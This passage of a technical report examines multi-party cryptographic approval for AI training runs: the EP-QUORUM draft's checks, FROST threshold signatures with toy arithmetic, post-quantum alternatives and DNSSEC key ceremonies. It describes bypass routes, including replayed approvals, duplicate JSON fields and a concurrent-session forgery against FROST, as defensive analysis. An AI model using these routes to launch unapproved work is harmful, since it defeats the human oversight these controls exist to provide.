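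With split knowledge, if the two halves of the secret have to be combined on one computer, malicious software there can copy the whole secret and reuse it without either person. Digital signatures avoid this because the private keys never have to be combined. Each signature is also valid for only one request, whereas a passphrase may unlock the same weights for any purpose.

### Leadership's acceptance of risk

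In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued practices under which a training run is to start only when senior leadership accepts the risk. This is closer to the purpose of a launch quorum than a rule about weights is, because it applies before the model exists and concerns whether the run should happen.

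It also makes somebody accountable, because an executive who has accepted a documented risk will find it harder to claim later that the engineers acted without permission. But senior executives are among the people a quorum is meant to restrain, and they may have promised investors a new model by a certain date. Leadership's acceptance therefore protects much better against an employee who starts an unauthorised run than against reckless leaders.

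A company could combine acceptance by leadership with a quorum by requiring an executive's signature but not letting executives approve a run alone, however many of them sign. The approval policy might require signatures from one executive, one member of the security team and one outside auditor. Leadership would remain responsible for the decision, but the security team or the auditor could block the run by refusing to sign.

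### Review, consent, permission and quorum

These controls create different obstacles for a researcher who wants to start a run, although all of them could be called "approval".

| Control | What has to happen | How someone could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Review | People examine the plan and reach a decision | Ignore the decision, if no software enforces it |
| Second person's consent | Another authorised person agrees to the action | Recruit or deceive that person, or forge the record of consent |
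| Central permission service | A service authorises the job, and other software refuses to proceed without it | Take control of the service, or run software that skips the check |
| Cryptographic quorum | A verifier counts enough valid signatures on the exact job manifest | Obtain enough keys or willing signers, change the approval policy, or replace the verifier |

OpenAI's safety cases and the US agencies' rule on accepting risk involve review. The SL5 draft and Anthropic's rule require a second person to consent to certain operations, and Control Room is a central permission service. None of the published descriptions discussed here includes a verifier that counts several approvers' signatures on a training manifest.

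A developer could build a multi-signer approval system on top of a service like Control Room. The requester would submit a manifest, and the service would issue an identifier only after collecting the required signatures. The inference engines should then check the signatures themselves and confirm that the job matches the manifest. If they accepted any identifier from the service, an administrator who controlled the service could still authorise a job alone. For runs that do not need an inference engine, the software that assigns jobs to chips could do the check instead. The engineers could keep the existing stop order, which a single person or a monitor can send.

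## What the approval record must contain: the EP-QUORUM draft

EP-QUORUM, Schrock's draft applying the two-person rule to actions by AI agents, defines in detail what an approval is and when several approvals form a valid set. A verifier needs both definitions before it can count three approvals. Most of the draft's checks would carry over to training runs.

EP-QUORUM is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is one person's proposal, which the IETF has not adopted. Version 04, apparently the latest, dates from 6 September 2026 and expires on 10 March 2027. EP-QUORUM relies on a longer base draft about receipts for human approvals. Schrock labels the base draft "Standards Track", but the IETF's page for it lists no intended status.

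Three implementations of EP-QUORUM's checks, in JavaScript, Python and Go, give the same results on the published test cases. They share one repository, though, and Schrock describes the matching results as a consistency check by a single team. The draft seems to have had no outside review.

### What the verifier checks

An approver signs more than the manifest's hash. In the base draft, Schrock puts that hash into a small record, slightly different for each approver, and the approver's device signs the hash of the whole record. For manifest M and approver i, the record C(i) and the signature s(i) are roughly

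`C(i) = (H(M), H(policy), requester, approver i, audience, attempt number, nonce, issue time, expiry)`

`s(i) = Sign(sk(i), H(C(i)))`

The audience is the system meant to act on the approval. Every approver gets the same attempt number but a different nonce.

The verifier checks each signature against the approver's public key. Schrock recommends keeping each private key inside a phone, laptop or security key that signs only after its owner enters a PIN or passes a biometric check. If one signature is invalid, the whole set fails, even if three others are valid. Anyone who could add an invalid signature to the record could therefore block a job, so the service that collects approvals has to reject invalid signatures as they arrive. The verifier then repeats every check.

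Each record must contain the hash of the manifest. The approver must also be on the policy's list, in the role given there. Even a genuine signature leads to a refusal if the employee isn't on the list for this kind of job.

To confirm that the approvers are distinct, the verifier compares their names with each other and with the requester's, and separately compares the public keys. It then checks the number of approvals against the required number.

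By default, every approval must be timestamped within 15 minutes of the first. The limit gives an attacker less time to obtain the missing approvals once some exist. Fifteen minutes may suit a bank transfer, but three people might need three days to read the plan for a two-month training run. The designer would then have to raise the limit to 259,200 seconds, which would also give an attacker three days.

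None of this shows that anybody read the manifest. Schrock would limit quorums to rare, high-stakes actions, and warns that adding signers can make things worse because each may assume the others have looked. The system should also record when each approver first opened a request and when they signed. An approval signed five seconds after opening is evidence of rubber-stamping, but the service that collects approvals also supplies those times and could falsify them.

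### Approvals in a fixed order

A company might want its outside auditor to sign only after the security team has finished its review. EP-QUORUM has an optional ordered mode for this. The plain version checks only that the approvals match the order of the list and that their stated times increase. In the stronger version, each later approver signs a digest of the completed earlier approval:

`link(S) = SHA-256(D ‖ S)`

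Here S is the earlier approval, including its signature, in a standard encoding. D is a fixed label that keeps this hash separate from hashes made for other purposes, and ‖ means concatenation.

Up to version 03, which Schrock published in July 2026, the link covered only the text that the earlier approver was going to sign. Somebody could prepare all the texts in advance and collect the signatures in reverse, from the auditor first to security last, and the finished record would still look in order. Version 04 prevents this by including a digest of the earlier signature in the link, which nobody can compute until that signature exists. It still doesn't prove when anyone signed, or that the auditor read the earlier approval. Schrock claims no formal proof of the new construction.

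The ordered mode is also a poor fit for a three-of-five rule. It requires the first three people on the list to sign, so the fourth and fifth cannot stand in for someone on holiday.

### Who supplies the list of approvers

All these checks compare the approvals with a policy and a set of public keys. If the requester also supplies the policy and keys, the checks are worthless. She could invent three approvers, generate their keys herself and include a policy that names them. Every signature would be valid, and every name and key would be distinct.

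*Job Signature Authentication*, the undated documentation of a small job-running program, describes a design with this weakness. The program checks each signature against the public key submitted with it, then takes its list of authorised signers from the signatures themselves. The sample request also includes an administrator's secret, which may keep outsiders away, but an insider with that secret could sign with newly made keys, without a colleague's approval. Anyone who builds the program can turn off signature checking by removing one word from its settings. The developers describe its security as "Production-ready", although they list key distribution, revocation and expiry as work still to do.

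EP-QUORUM avoids this by requiring the relying party, which for a training job is the launch verifier, to get the policy from an authenticated source outside the submitted record. If the record contains a different policy, the verifier must refuse it.

The same goes for the approver directory, the signed list that connects each approver's name to a public key. In the base draft, Schrock notes that a company hired to run the approval service cannot forge an approver's signature, but if it controls the directory, it can enrol its own key under that approver's name. The organisation that relies on the approvals should therefore sign the directory with its own key. If it delegates the work, an administrator or a quorum of existing approvers has to countersign each new entry. Changes to the approver list are thus as sensitive as the approvals, and making them safely is a hard problem in itself.

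### Why a pass is not permission

Schrock calls a set of approvals that passes every check "approval evidence", not a complete authorization. The checks depend only on the policy, the manifest's hash and the approvals, so their result doesn't change over time. They cannot detect that the job has already run, that an approver has left the company or that a court has since forbidden the project. The launch system has to check for such things separately before it starts the job.

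In version 01, from June 2026, Schrock wrote that no action "is authorized" until the full quorum holds, which a reader could take to mean that a full quorum is enough to authorize the action. Schrock is more careful in version 04, which leaves the decision to the system that acts.

The base draft's pre-launch procedure returns satisfied, refuse or indeterminate. The result is indeterminate when the verifier cannot get something it needs, such as the current list of revoked keys. A training cluster should then keep the job waiting, since a network fault doesn't justify starting the job or discarding three valid approvals.

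Schrock also grades deployments by how easily someone could avoid the check. In the strongest kind, the system that performs the action verifies the approvals itself. In a weaker kind, a separate layer verifies them before the request reaches that system, and an operator who controls the layer's code can bypass it. The weakest kind only stores approvals for auditors. A web portal that checks signatures and then passes jobs to an ordinary scheduler would get the middle grade. To get the top grade, the scheduler would have to verify the approvals itself and allow no other way to start a job.

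### An invented job

In this invented example, a company wants to train a model on 24,576 accelerators for 60 days, or 35,389,440 accelerator-hours. Three of five approvers must sign, including at least one from the security team. The signatures would need to cover the following fields.

| Field | Value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and configuration | A SHA-256 digest of each | Swapping files after approval |
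| Hardware | 24,576 accelerators | Running on a larger scale |
| Duration | 60 days and 35,389,440 accelerator-hours | Running for longer, or restarting without limit |
| Cluster | One named cluster | Using the approvals on a different cluster |
| Policy version | Version 7, with its digest | Counting the signatures under a looser rule |
| Unique number | 128 random bits | Reusing approvals, or combining them from separate attempts |
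| Expiry | Seven days after the request | Launching on stale approvals |

The job must start before the expiry but can finish after it. The launch system has to generate the unique number, because a requester could reuse one from an earlier attempt. The designer could put the last four fields in the manifest or, as Schrock mostly does, in the record that contains the manifest's hash.

EP-QUORUM cannot express the condition about the security team. In its unordered mode, any three people on the list are enough. If the five are two security officers, two research managers and an outside auditor, the managers and the auditor could approve the job without security. The designer must add a minimum for each role to the policy and write verifier code to enforce it. This rule excludes only one of the ten possible trios, but it lets the two security officers block any job by themselves. Without it,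 blocking a job takes three refusals.

It is less clear what should happen when one approver actively refuses. Schrock makes a signed denial final, which would give each of the five approvers a veto, but also describes one person's dissent within a quorum as evidence for the relying party to weigh. A designer would have to choose, and I think most would treat a denial as final only for the person who signed it and show it to the remaining approvers.

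### Getting the same bytes from the same manifest

Hash functions work on bytes, and one manifest can have many byte sequences. These two lines are in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and describe the same job:

`{"days": 60, "accelerators": 24576}`

`{"accelerators":24576,"days":60}`

The two versions have completely different SHA-256 hashes. If an approver's laptop produced the first and the launch verifier produced the second, the verifier would reject a genuine approval. The programs therefore need a canonical encoding, a set of rules that always produces the same bytes from the same data.

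Both of Schrock's drafts use the RFC Editor's *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (2020), which is a published specification but not a candidate for an Internet Standard. The scheme sorts the field names and gives numbers and text a fixed format, so both lines above would become the second one. *JSON Canonicalization*, the documentation of a program for the scheme, notes that it keeps the order of items within a list, so two manifests that list the same data files in a different order would have different hashes. This may be desirable, since the order of training data can affect the model, but a designer who doesn't care about the order should sort the list before hashing.

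A more dangerous case is one file that two programs read differently:

`{"accelerators":1024,"accelerators":24576}`

If a manifest repeats a field name, some programs keep the first value and others the last, so an approver's screen might show 1,024 accelerators while the cluster starts 24,576. Schrock requires every program to reject repeated field names. Programs must also reject fractions and whole numbers above 2⁵³ − 1, or about 9 × 10¹⁵, because programming languages may round them differently. A manifest would therefore have to write a limit of 10²⁶ operations or a learning rate of 0.0003 as text. As text, "0.0003" and "3e-4" would give different hashes although they mean the same thing.

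The company could avoid canonical encoding by having everyone sign and keep the exact bytes of the original file. This is simpler, but any program that opened and resaved the file might invalidate the signatures. It also wouldn't help with repeated field names, since the approver's software and the launcher could still interpret identical bytes differently.

### Five tests

Suppose the requester replaces one data file after three people have signed. If she updates the manifest to match, the approvals still contain the old hash, and the action-binding check refuses the job. If she edits the hash inside the approvals too, the signature check fails. But if she replaces the file and leaves the manifest alone, every check passes. The designer must add a rule that the launcher recomputes the digests from the files it is about to load. (A misleading screen is a different problem, because the approvers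 then sign the wrong manifest from the start.)

The distinct-people check refuses a job if two of its approvals come from keys listed under one name, and the distinct-keys check refuses it if both come from the same key listed under two names. One person can still pass both checks by enrolling one key under her own name and a different one under an invented colleague's. Only a rule about enrolment can prevent this, such as requiring two witnesses to meet each new approver and check that person's identity against an employment record. Even that wouldn't stop a colleague from lending her a security key and its PIN. The distinct-people check is also optional in EP-QUORUM, though on by default, so a launch verifier should refuse any policy that turns it off.

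A requester could resubmit the same manifest and approvals a month after the run has ended. They would still pass EP-QUORUM's time window, which compares the approvals' times with each other, not with the current date. The base draft's pre-launch procedure would reject them because the seven-day expiry has passed. But if the first run ended within a day, the requester could resubmit before the expiry, so the launch system also needs a list of the unique numbers it has already used. It must mark a number as used in the same step that accepts the job, or two copies submitted at the same moment might both start. The list protects only the systems that share it, which is one reason to name the cluster.

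The unique number also prevents a requester from reusing approvals from a lapsed attempt. Suppose two approvers sign in March, but the others decline and the attempt lapses. In April the requester submits an identical manifest, gets one new signature, and adds the two from March to make three. The verifier rejects the set because the March approvals have a different number.

In the fourth test, a security officer signs on Monday, the company removes her as an approver on Wednesday, and the job is due to start on Thursday. An offline check would accept her signature, because her key was valid when she signed. If the company removed her from the policy's list, the policy's digest changed, and the verifier rejects all the approvals collected under the old version. This is safe, but the other two approvers have to sign again. If the company only revoked her key, the verifier checks for revocation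 under the base draft when the policy requires it. The designer should always require this check for a launch and set a maximum age for the revocation data, perhaps an hour.

The draft discards even a signature that she gave honestly while she still had the authority, because the date on it doesn't prove when she signed. The signer's device or the approval service supplies the time, so a thief with her key could write Monday's date on Thursday. Getting one more signature is easier than proving the order of events, which Schrock says would take an independent record, such as a log that had already accepted the signature.

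In the last test, a power failure stops the job on day 20. The launch system has already used the unique number and the seven-day deadline has passed, so a strict verifier rejects the restart. Schrock allows a repeated request to return the permission already granted, as long as it never creates a second usable one, but this isn't enough for a two-month computation, so the designer must add a restart rule.

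Such a rule could let the launch system restart the same manifest on the same cluster until the approved hours run out. After 20 days the job has used 11,796,480 accelerator-hours, which leaves 23,592,960. The launch system would first have to confirm that the original job had stopped, because after a network fault it might still be running, and restarting would create a second copy. It would also have to check the saved model the job resumes from. That file didn't exist when the approvers signed, so its digest isn't in the manifest, and someone could substitute a different model. The launch system could record a digest each time the job saves its progress, and restart only from a file that matches. If a bug in the code caused the crash, fixing it changes the code digest, so the company needs three new signatures.

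## Threshold signatures: the FROST standard

In every scheme described so far, the verifier receives several signatures and counts them. With a threshold signature, the verifier checks one signature against one public key. At least m approvers must cooperate to produce that signature, and the private key never has to exist in one place.

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) sets out one such scheme in detail. The document is RFC 9591, part of the numbered series that includes the internet's technical standards. It represents the consensus of an internet research group on cryptography and states that it "is not a standard", although people often call FROST one. FROST has still had much more review than EP-QUORUM, and cryptographers have published security proofs for it.

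### Splitting a key into shares

FROST uses Shamir secret sharing, which relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. If two approvers are required, the secret is where a random line crosses the vertical axis, and each approver gets a different point on the line. Any two approvers can find the crossing, but one alone cannot. Requiring three approvers takes a parabola, and requiring m approvers takes a curve of degree m − 1.

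This two-of-three example uses numbers small enough to check by hand, and so too small to be secure. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The secret is 7 and the line is f(x) = 7 + 3x.

`share 1 = 7 + 3 = 10`

`share 2 = 7 + 6 = 13 → 2`

`share 3 = 7 + 9 = 16 → 5`

Approver 1 knows only that the line passes through height 10 at x = 1. The secret could be 7 with a slope of 3, or 0 with a slope of 10. Every possible secret has exactly one matching line, so she cannot learn anything about the secret from her share alone.

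Two approvers can recover the secret by multiplying their shares by weights and adding the results. When approvers i and j cooperate, the weight for i is j / (j − i). Division modulo 11 means multiplying by whatever number undoes the divisor. To divide by 2, for example, multiply by 6, since 2 × 6 = 12 → 1. For approvers 1 and 3, the weights are

`λ(1) = 3 / (3 − 1) = 3 × 6 = 18 → 7`

`λ(3) = 1 / (1 − 3) → 5`

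and 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95 → 7, which is the secret.

However, a computer that did this sum would hold the whole key, and anyone who broke into it could sign alone. FROST uses the same weights but never adds up the shares themselves.

The public key is 2 raised to the secret, modulo 23. The secret here is 7, and 2⁷ = 128, which is 13 modulo 23. Powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat after 11 steps, which is why the shares are modulo 11. Calculating the public key from the secret is easy, but recovering the secret from the public key means solving the discrete logarithm problem. Anyone can do that here by trying all 11 possibilities. The groups that FROST uses have 2²⁵² elements or more, and no known method can solve the problem in them on an ordinary computer in a useful time.

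### Who creates the shares

The simplest arrangement is a trusted dealer, a computer that picks the secret, calculates the shares and sends them out. Connolly and colleagues describe this method and say that everyone has to trust the dealer to use good randomness, keep the secret confidential and delete it afterwards. A dealer that kept a copy of the secret could approve any training run alone, and nobody could distinguish its signature from one made by the approvers.

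A dealer could also hand out shares that don't lie on the same line, so that some pairs of approvers could never sign. To let approvers check for this, the dealer publishes 2 raised to each number in the formula for the line. In the example, these values are 2⁷ → 13 and 2³ = 8. Approver 3 computes 2⁵ = 32 → 9 from her share, then 13 × 8³ → 9 from the published values, and accepts the share because the results match. This check can't detect whether the dealer kept a secret copy.

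Distributed key generation does without the dealer. RFC 9591 mentions it but leaves the details to other documents. The basic idea is that every approver acts as the dealer for a small secret of their own, and each person adds up the shares they receive. Say the three approvers choose these lines:

| | Line | Sent to approver 1 | Sent to approver 2 | Sent to approver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approver 1 | 2 + x | 3 | 4 | 5 |
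| Approver 2 | 4 + 5x | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Approver 3 | 1 + 8x | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Total (modulo 11) | 7 + 3x | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The totals are the same shares as before, but this time nobody knew that the secret was 7. Each approver must commit to a line before seeing anyone else's contribution, because otherwise the last one could choose a line that steers the result.

Rival governments would presumably insist on distributed key generation, since none of them would trust another's dealer. A single company might accept a dealer run on an offline computer, which it then destroys in front of witnesses. Either way, how hard the shares are to steal depends on where the approvers store them, which the next section covers.

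### Two rounds and a check

Approvers 1 and 3 now want to sign a job manifest. A program called the coordinator passes messages between them and holds no secrets. An attacker who controls the coordinator and up to m − 1 approvers still cannot forge a FROST signature.

In the first round, each approver picks a random number, the nonce, and sends the coordinator a commitment, which is 2 raised to the nonce. Unlike the nonces in earlier sections, these have to stay secret. Approver 1 picks 4 and sends 2⁴ = 16. Approver 3 picks 9 and sends 2⁹ = 512 → 6. Multiplying the two commitments gives the combined commitment, R = 16 × 6 = 96 → 4.

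In the second round, the coordinator sends both approvers the manifest and the list of commitments. Each approver's device hashes R, the public key and the manifest together to get a number called the challenge. Suppose it is 5. Each device then computes a partial response, which is the nonce plus the product of its weight, its share and the challenge:

`z(1) = 4 + 7 × 10 × 5 = 354 → 2`

`z(3) = 9 + 5 × 5 × 5 = 134 → 2`

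The coordinator adds these to get z = 4. The finished signature is the pair R = 4 and z = 4. The verifier recomputes the challenge c from R, the public key PK and the manifest, and checks that

`2^z = R × PK^c   (modulo 23)`

The left side is 2⁴ = 16. On the right, 13⁵ reduces to 4, and 4 × 4 = 16, so the signature is valid. The check works because the nonces add up to the exponent that produces R, and the weighted shares add up to the secret 7. The weighted shares are added only as part of the responses, where the nonces hide their sum.

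The equation is the one for a Schnorr signature, a common type that a single person can also make. Existing software for Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, accepts signatures from one version of FROST.

If an approver uses a nonce twice, it no longer hides her share. Suppose approver 1 uses the nonce 4 again when the challenge is 8. Her response is 4 + 7 × 10 × 8 = 564, which is 3 modulo 11. Anyone who has both responses can subtract them, which cancels the nonce and leaves 1 = 7 × 3 × share. The only solution modulo 11 is 10, her share. RFC 9591 therefore requires devices to delete each nonce after one use. Restoring a signing program from a backup might bring back a used nonce, so the approvers' devices need protection against this.

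### Why FROST uses a second nonce

The example leaves out two parts of FROST: a second nonce for each approver, and a number called the binding factor. The real response is

`z(i) = d(i) + e(i) × ρ(i) + λ(i) × sk(i) × c`

Here d(i) and e(i) are approver i's two nonces, sk(i) is the approver's key share, and ρ(i) is the binding factor, a hash of the public key, the message, all the approvers' commitments and the approver's number. To match, each approver in the example would contribute 2^d(i) × (2^e(i))^ρ(i) to the combined commitment, instead of 2 raised to a single nonce.

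Without these additions, an attacker who opens several signing sessions at once can forge a signature. Suppose the attacker controls the coordinator and wants approval for a dangerous manifest that the honest approvers would reject. The attack goes like this:

1. The attacker starts k sessions and collects the commitments from each, R(1) to R(k), before choosing what anyone will sign.
2. The attacker multiplies them together to get R*, and computes the challenge c* that the dangerous manifest would have with that commitment.
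3. The attacker searches for k harmless manifests, one for each session, whose challenges add up to c*.
4. The honest approvers read the harmless manifests and sign them.
5. The attacker adds up the responses. Each session's response satisfies 2^z(j) = R(j) × PK^c(j), and multiplying these equations together gives 2^(sum of the z(j)) = R* × PK^c*. This is a valid signature on the dangerous manifest, which no honest approver has seen.

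With the small numbers used above, two harmless manifests with challenges 3 and 9 would yield a signature on any manifest with challenge 1, because 3 + 9 = 12, which reduces to 1 modulo 11.

The search needs a huge number of harmless manifests, which varying the text in a free-text comment field would provide. Nick estimates the work for a related scheme, in which every signer must take part, in *Insecure Shortcuts in MuSig*. With four sessions open at once, the search takes about 2⁸⁷ operations, which is out of reach for most attackers. With 32,000 sessions, it takes about 2³², which an ordinary computer can manage. *On the Security of Two-Round Multi-Signatures* (Drijvers, Edalatnejad and colleagues, 2018) had already pointed out serious security problems in several schemes of this kind.

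People who read each manifest would never have 32,000 sessions open, but an automated signing service might. Cryptographers have also found faster attacks since then, so limiting the number of sessions is not a safe substitute for fixing the scheme.

The binding factor prevents the attack by making each commitment depend on the message. When the attacker tries a different harmless manifest in session 2, the binding factors for that session change. This changes R(2), and therefore R* and c*, so the total the attacker is trying to reach changes with every attempt.

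None of this helps if an approver signs without reading the message. Connolly and colleagues recommend that applications validate each message, so that signers don't approve whatever the coordinator sends.

### Comparison with a signature list

A launch quorum could use either FROST or a signature list (several separate signatures on one manifest). The two compare as follows for a three-of-five rule.

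| | Signature list | Plain FROST |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns which approvers signed | Anyone who sees the list | The coordinator and the approvers who took part, but not the verifier |
| Size with Ed25519 | 192 bytes, plus any approver records | 64 bytes |
| Replacing an approver | Update the approval policy on every verifier | Give out new shares, with the same public key |
| An approver drops out | The other signatures stay valid | The remaining approvers start again with new nonces |
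| Does the verifier need to know the quorum rule? | Yes | No |

Signature size hardly matters for a cluster about to load terabytes of training data, but it matters more for Petrie's off-switch. The off-switch's circuits could check a threshold signature without extra logic if the signature scheme has a threshold version.

FROST would also make that design's permanent public keys less of a risk. IPTF, a group that publishes guidance for institutions using the Ethereum blockchain, describes share refresh, which replaces the approvers' shares but keeps the public key. In the example, the approvers could add a line that crosses the axis at zero, such as 5x. Their new shares would be 4, 1 and 9, and the secret would still be 7. A thief who stole approver 1's old share of 10 and later got approver 3's new share of 9 would calculate 7 × 10 + 5 × 9 = 115 → 5 instead of 7.

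But two old shares can still produce a valid signature together. If a company dismisses two of its three approvers and both have kept copies, they can go on signing for as long as any chip accepts the public key. With a signature list, the company only has to remove them from the policy and get the update to every verifier.

Dropouts are likely to be a problem when the signers are busy. In FROST, the coordinator has to choose the signers before anyone can respond, because each signer's weight depends on who else is signing. Approver 1's weight is 7 when she signs with approver 3, but 2 when she signs with approver 2. If approver 3 goes on holiday between the rounds, approver 1's response is unusable. Connolly and colleagues point to an additional protocol, ROAST, that lets signing finish despite such failures.

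Organisations that use threshold signatures to guard digital assets often avoid the scheduling problem by keeping the key shares on servers instead of with the approvers. In the arrangement IPTF describes, an employee approves a transfer on a dashboard, and the servers then run the signing protocol within moments. But the human approval is again only a database entry, and IPTF warns that a compromised policy engine, the program that controls when the servers sign, can release signatures that break the rules. A training quorum should therefore keep each share on a device that its approver controls and that shows the manifest before responding to a signing request, even if signing takes longer.

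Hiding the quorum rule from the verifier also has a drawback. A public key whose private half is split among five governments looks the same as one whose private half is on a single laptop. To tell them apart, an inspector who reads the key from a chip would need evidence about how the signers generated it. With a signature list, the verifier can at least enforce the number of keys.

FROST also treats all shares as equal. It cannot express a rule such as "three approvers, including someone from security" unless the security team has a separate key and the verifier requires two signatures. Everyone in a FROST session signs the same message, so a designer would have to drop or separately store the details that differ between approvers in EP-QUORUM, such as each approver's name and time of signing.

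### Finding out who signed

If a training run turns out to have been reckless, the company's board may want to know who approved it. A signature list would give the board the names, but a plain FROST signature shows only that enough key shares took part. The board would have to rely on other records, so IPTF recommends keeping an audit log of approvals, denials and signing events. If the people under investigation can edit that log, it has the same weakness as a ticketing system.

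The coordinator's records seem to offer a solution. The coordinator receives a partial response from each approver, can check it against a public value for that approver's share, and could save it as evidence. In the example, approver 1's public value is 2¹⁰ → 12, and her response passes because 2² = 4 and 16 × 12³⁵ → 4.

This evidence is worthless if m approvers collude, because m points determine the whole curve and so reveal everyone else's share. From their shares of 10 and 5, approvers 1 and 3 can calculate that the line is 7 + 3x and that approver 2's share is 2. They could then run the protocol as if approvers 1 and 2 had signed, and the saved responses would implicate approver 2, who is innocent. Having each approver sign their protocol messages with a personal key would prevent the framing, but those signatures would amount to a signature list, and the colluders could leave them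 out because the verifier doesn't require them.

Supporters of threshold signatures can reply that only some schemes keep the signers anonymous. In *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, Boneh and Komlo distinguish fully private schemes, whose signatures reveal nothing about the signers, from accountable ones, whose signatures identify every signer. They also propose a hybrid called TAPS, in which a signature hides the signers from the public but someone with a secret tracing key can identify them.

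This might suit a training quorum with outside members. An auditor could refuse or approve a controversial run without facing a public campaign, while a court or regulator with the tracing key could still hold the signers to account. If the company held the tracing key, its executives could learn which employees had supported them, and could decline to trace a signature that embarrassed them.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability*, criticise TAPS because it relies on one central party to combine the signatures and another to trace them, and everyone must assume both are honest. They propose spreading each job among several parties. This may work well where signers need privacy from the public, but it adds two more groups of people to appoint and keep honest.

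For training runs, a signature list seems the better default because named signatures deter collusion. A company that wants to keep the names from outsiders can restrict who sees the list. The case for FROST is strongest when the verifier can't be changed and accepts only one signature, as with a circuit in a chip. The designer could then also require a signature list in the launch software, though someone who got around the software would leave no names.

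### Post-quantum signatures and separate approval

The choice also affects how easily a quorum can change its signature algorithm. An attacker with a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem and work out the private key from the public key (in the example, 7 from 13) without stealing any shares. FROST does not protect against this. *Thresholding Post-Quantum Signatures* (De Sclavis, Nardelli and Pedicini, 2026) finds that threshold signatures in practical use still mostly rely on algorithms with the same weakness, because those algorithms are more efficient.

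A single training approval faces little danger because it expires within days. A chip with a permanent public key is more exposed, since it may still be running when such a computer exists. Old approval records would also lose value as evidence, because somebody could forge new ones with old dates.

According to *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026), a US executive order of June 2026 requires federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum digital signatures by the end of 2031, and extends post-quantum requirements to federal contractors. NIST has standardised replacements, including ML-DSA, which is based on mathematical structures called lattices, and SLH-DSA, which is based on hash functions, but only for individual signers.

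With a signature list, approvers can switch to a new algorithm at different times, each by creating and registering a new key, provided the verifier supports the algorithm. Until all of them have switched, a quorum is only as secure as the weakest algorithm its members use.

Changing the algorithm behind a threshold signature is much harder. FROST works because its response only involves multiplying the key by a number and adding a nonce, so approvers can do the calculation on their shares and add up the results. SLH-DSA hashes its secret, and the hashes of the shares do not add up to the hash of the secret. The approvers would have to compute the hash jointly without revealing their shares to each other, which Porechna describes as too resource-intensive to be practical. Researchers have built threshold versions of ML-DSA, but these are new protocols that need new shares and new security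 analysis.

Porechna argues that showing who approved and showing that enough people approved are separable jobs, which threshold signatures combine, and that only the second needs a threshold. In her design, each approver signs with any ordinary signature algorithm, and the signature identifies them. The approvers also produce a threshold seal, a number they can calculate only if enough of them contribute secret shares. The verifier checks both the signatures and the seal.

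The seal for a manifest is k₁x + k₂, where x is a number derived from the manifest's hash, and k₁ and k₂ are secrets that the approvers have split in advance. To reuse the small example, let k₁ = 4, k₂ = 6 and x = 2. Approver number i holds 4 + 2i as a share of k₁ and 6 + i as a share of k₂. The correct seal is 4 × 2 + 6 = 14, which reduces to 3 modulo 11.

`approver 1 holds 6 and 7:    6 × 2 + 7 = 19 → 8`

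`approver 3 holds 10 and 9:   10 × 2 + 9 = 29 → 7`

`combined with the weights 7 and 5:   7 × 8 + 5 × 7 = 91 → 3`

Each approver reveals their two shares along with the result, and the verifier checks the shares against hashes recorded when the approvers set up the system. The secrets can be used for only one approval, so the approvers prepare a large batch. Porechna estimates that preparing 10,000 approvals for 20 members would require each member to send about 12 megabytes.

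Since the seal doesn't involve the signature algorithm, an approver can switch to a post-quantum signature without changing the threshold part. The seal also protects against a thief with enough stolen signing keys to pass an ordinary count, because the thief can't produce the seal without the shares. It adds little protection if each approver keeps the key and the shares on the same laptop, and it doesn't help against approvers who take bribes, as Porechna acknowledges.

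When an approver signs, they reveal their shares for that approval, and afterward only their signing key protects their contribution. If three approvers sign a manifest and the launch doesn't happen, a thief with all three signing keys could attach the revealed shares to a different manifest. So the launch system should retire the secrets from every lapsed attempt, particularly if it gives approvers several days to decide.

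The design is new and comes from one author at EternaX Labs, which has published a demonstration program. That program uses pre-quantum signature algorithms, and how to refresh shares without interrupting approvals is still an open question. It would be premature to rely on the design for training runs, but its proposed separation of the signature algorithm from the rule for counting approvals doesn't depend on the seal, since a signature list already provides it.

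A follow-up paper, *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (Porechna, 2026), compares six design families on three properties: whether an unmodified verifier accepts the result as one ordinary signature, whether any single party could authorise something alone, and whether the signature algorithm can change without rebuilding the threshold part. None of the six does well on all three, though Porechna does not claim that doing so is impossible. With FROST and distributed key generation, the algorithm cannot easily be replaced. A signature list does not produce a single ordinary signature. An HSM that signs with a complete key after counting approvals has both of those properties, but anyone who compromises the HSM can sign alone.

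A launch verifier on a cluster is software, so its designer can make it count signatures and loses almost nothing by giving up the single ordinary signature. The designer of a fixed circuit has a harder choice, because they must choose the signature algorithm before the chip is made. A pre-quantum algorithm would allow FROST but might become unsafe during the chip's life, while a post-quantum one would require a newer threshold protocol, an HSM, or enough extra circuitry to check several signatures.

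## Where signing keys live: the DNSSEC root key ceremonies

For more than a decade, the organisations that run the internet's domain name system have required a quorum to use the DNSSEC root key, and they publish most of what happens when they use it. The whole key is stored in an HSM, which signs only after enough people have unlocked it.

The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as example.org into a computer's numeric address. DNSSEC adds digital signatures to DNS answers so that software can detect forged ones. The signatures form a chain that starts at the root zone, the list of top-level domains such as .org and .jp. Verisign, an American company, signs that list with a zone signing key (ZSK). The key signing key (KSK) signs each ZSK. The public half of the KSK is the trust root for DNS software around the world.

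Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the non-profit ICANN, keeps the private half of the KSK. PTI carries out the work of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) and publishes many of its records under that name. No one may have a role in unlocking both the KSK and Verisign's ZSK.

### Seven people to unlock one device

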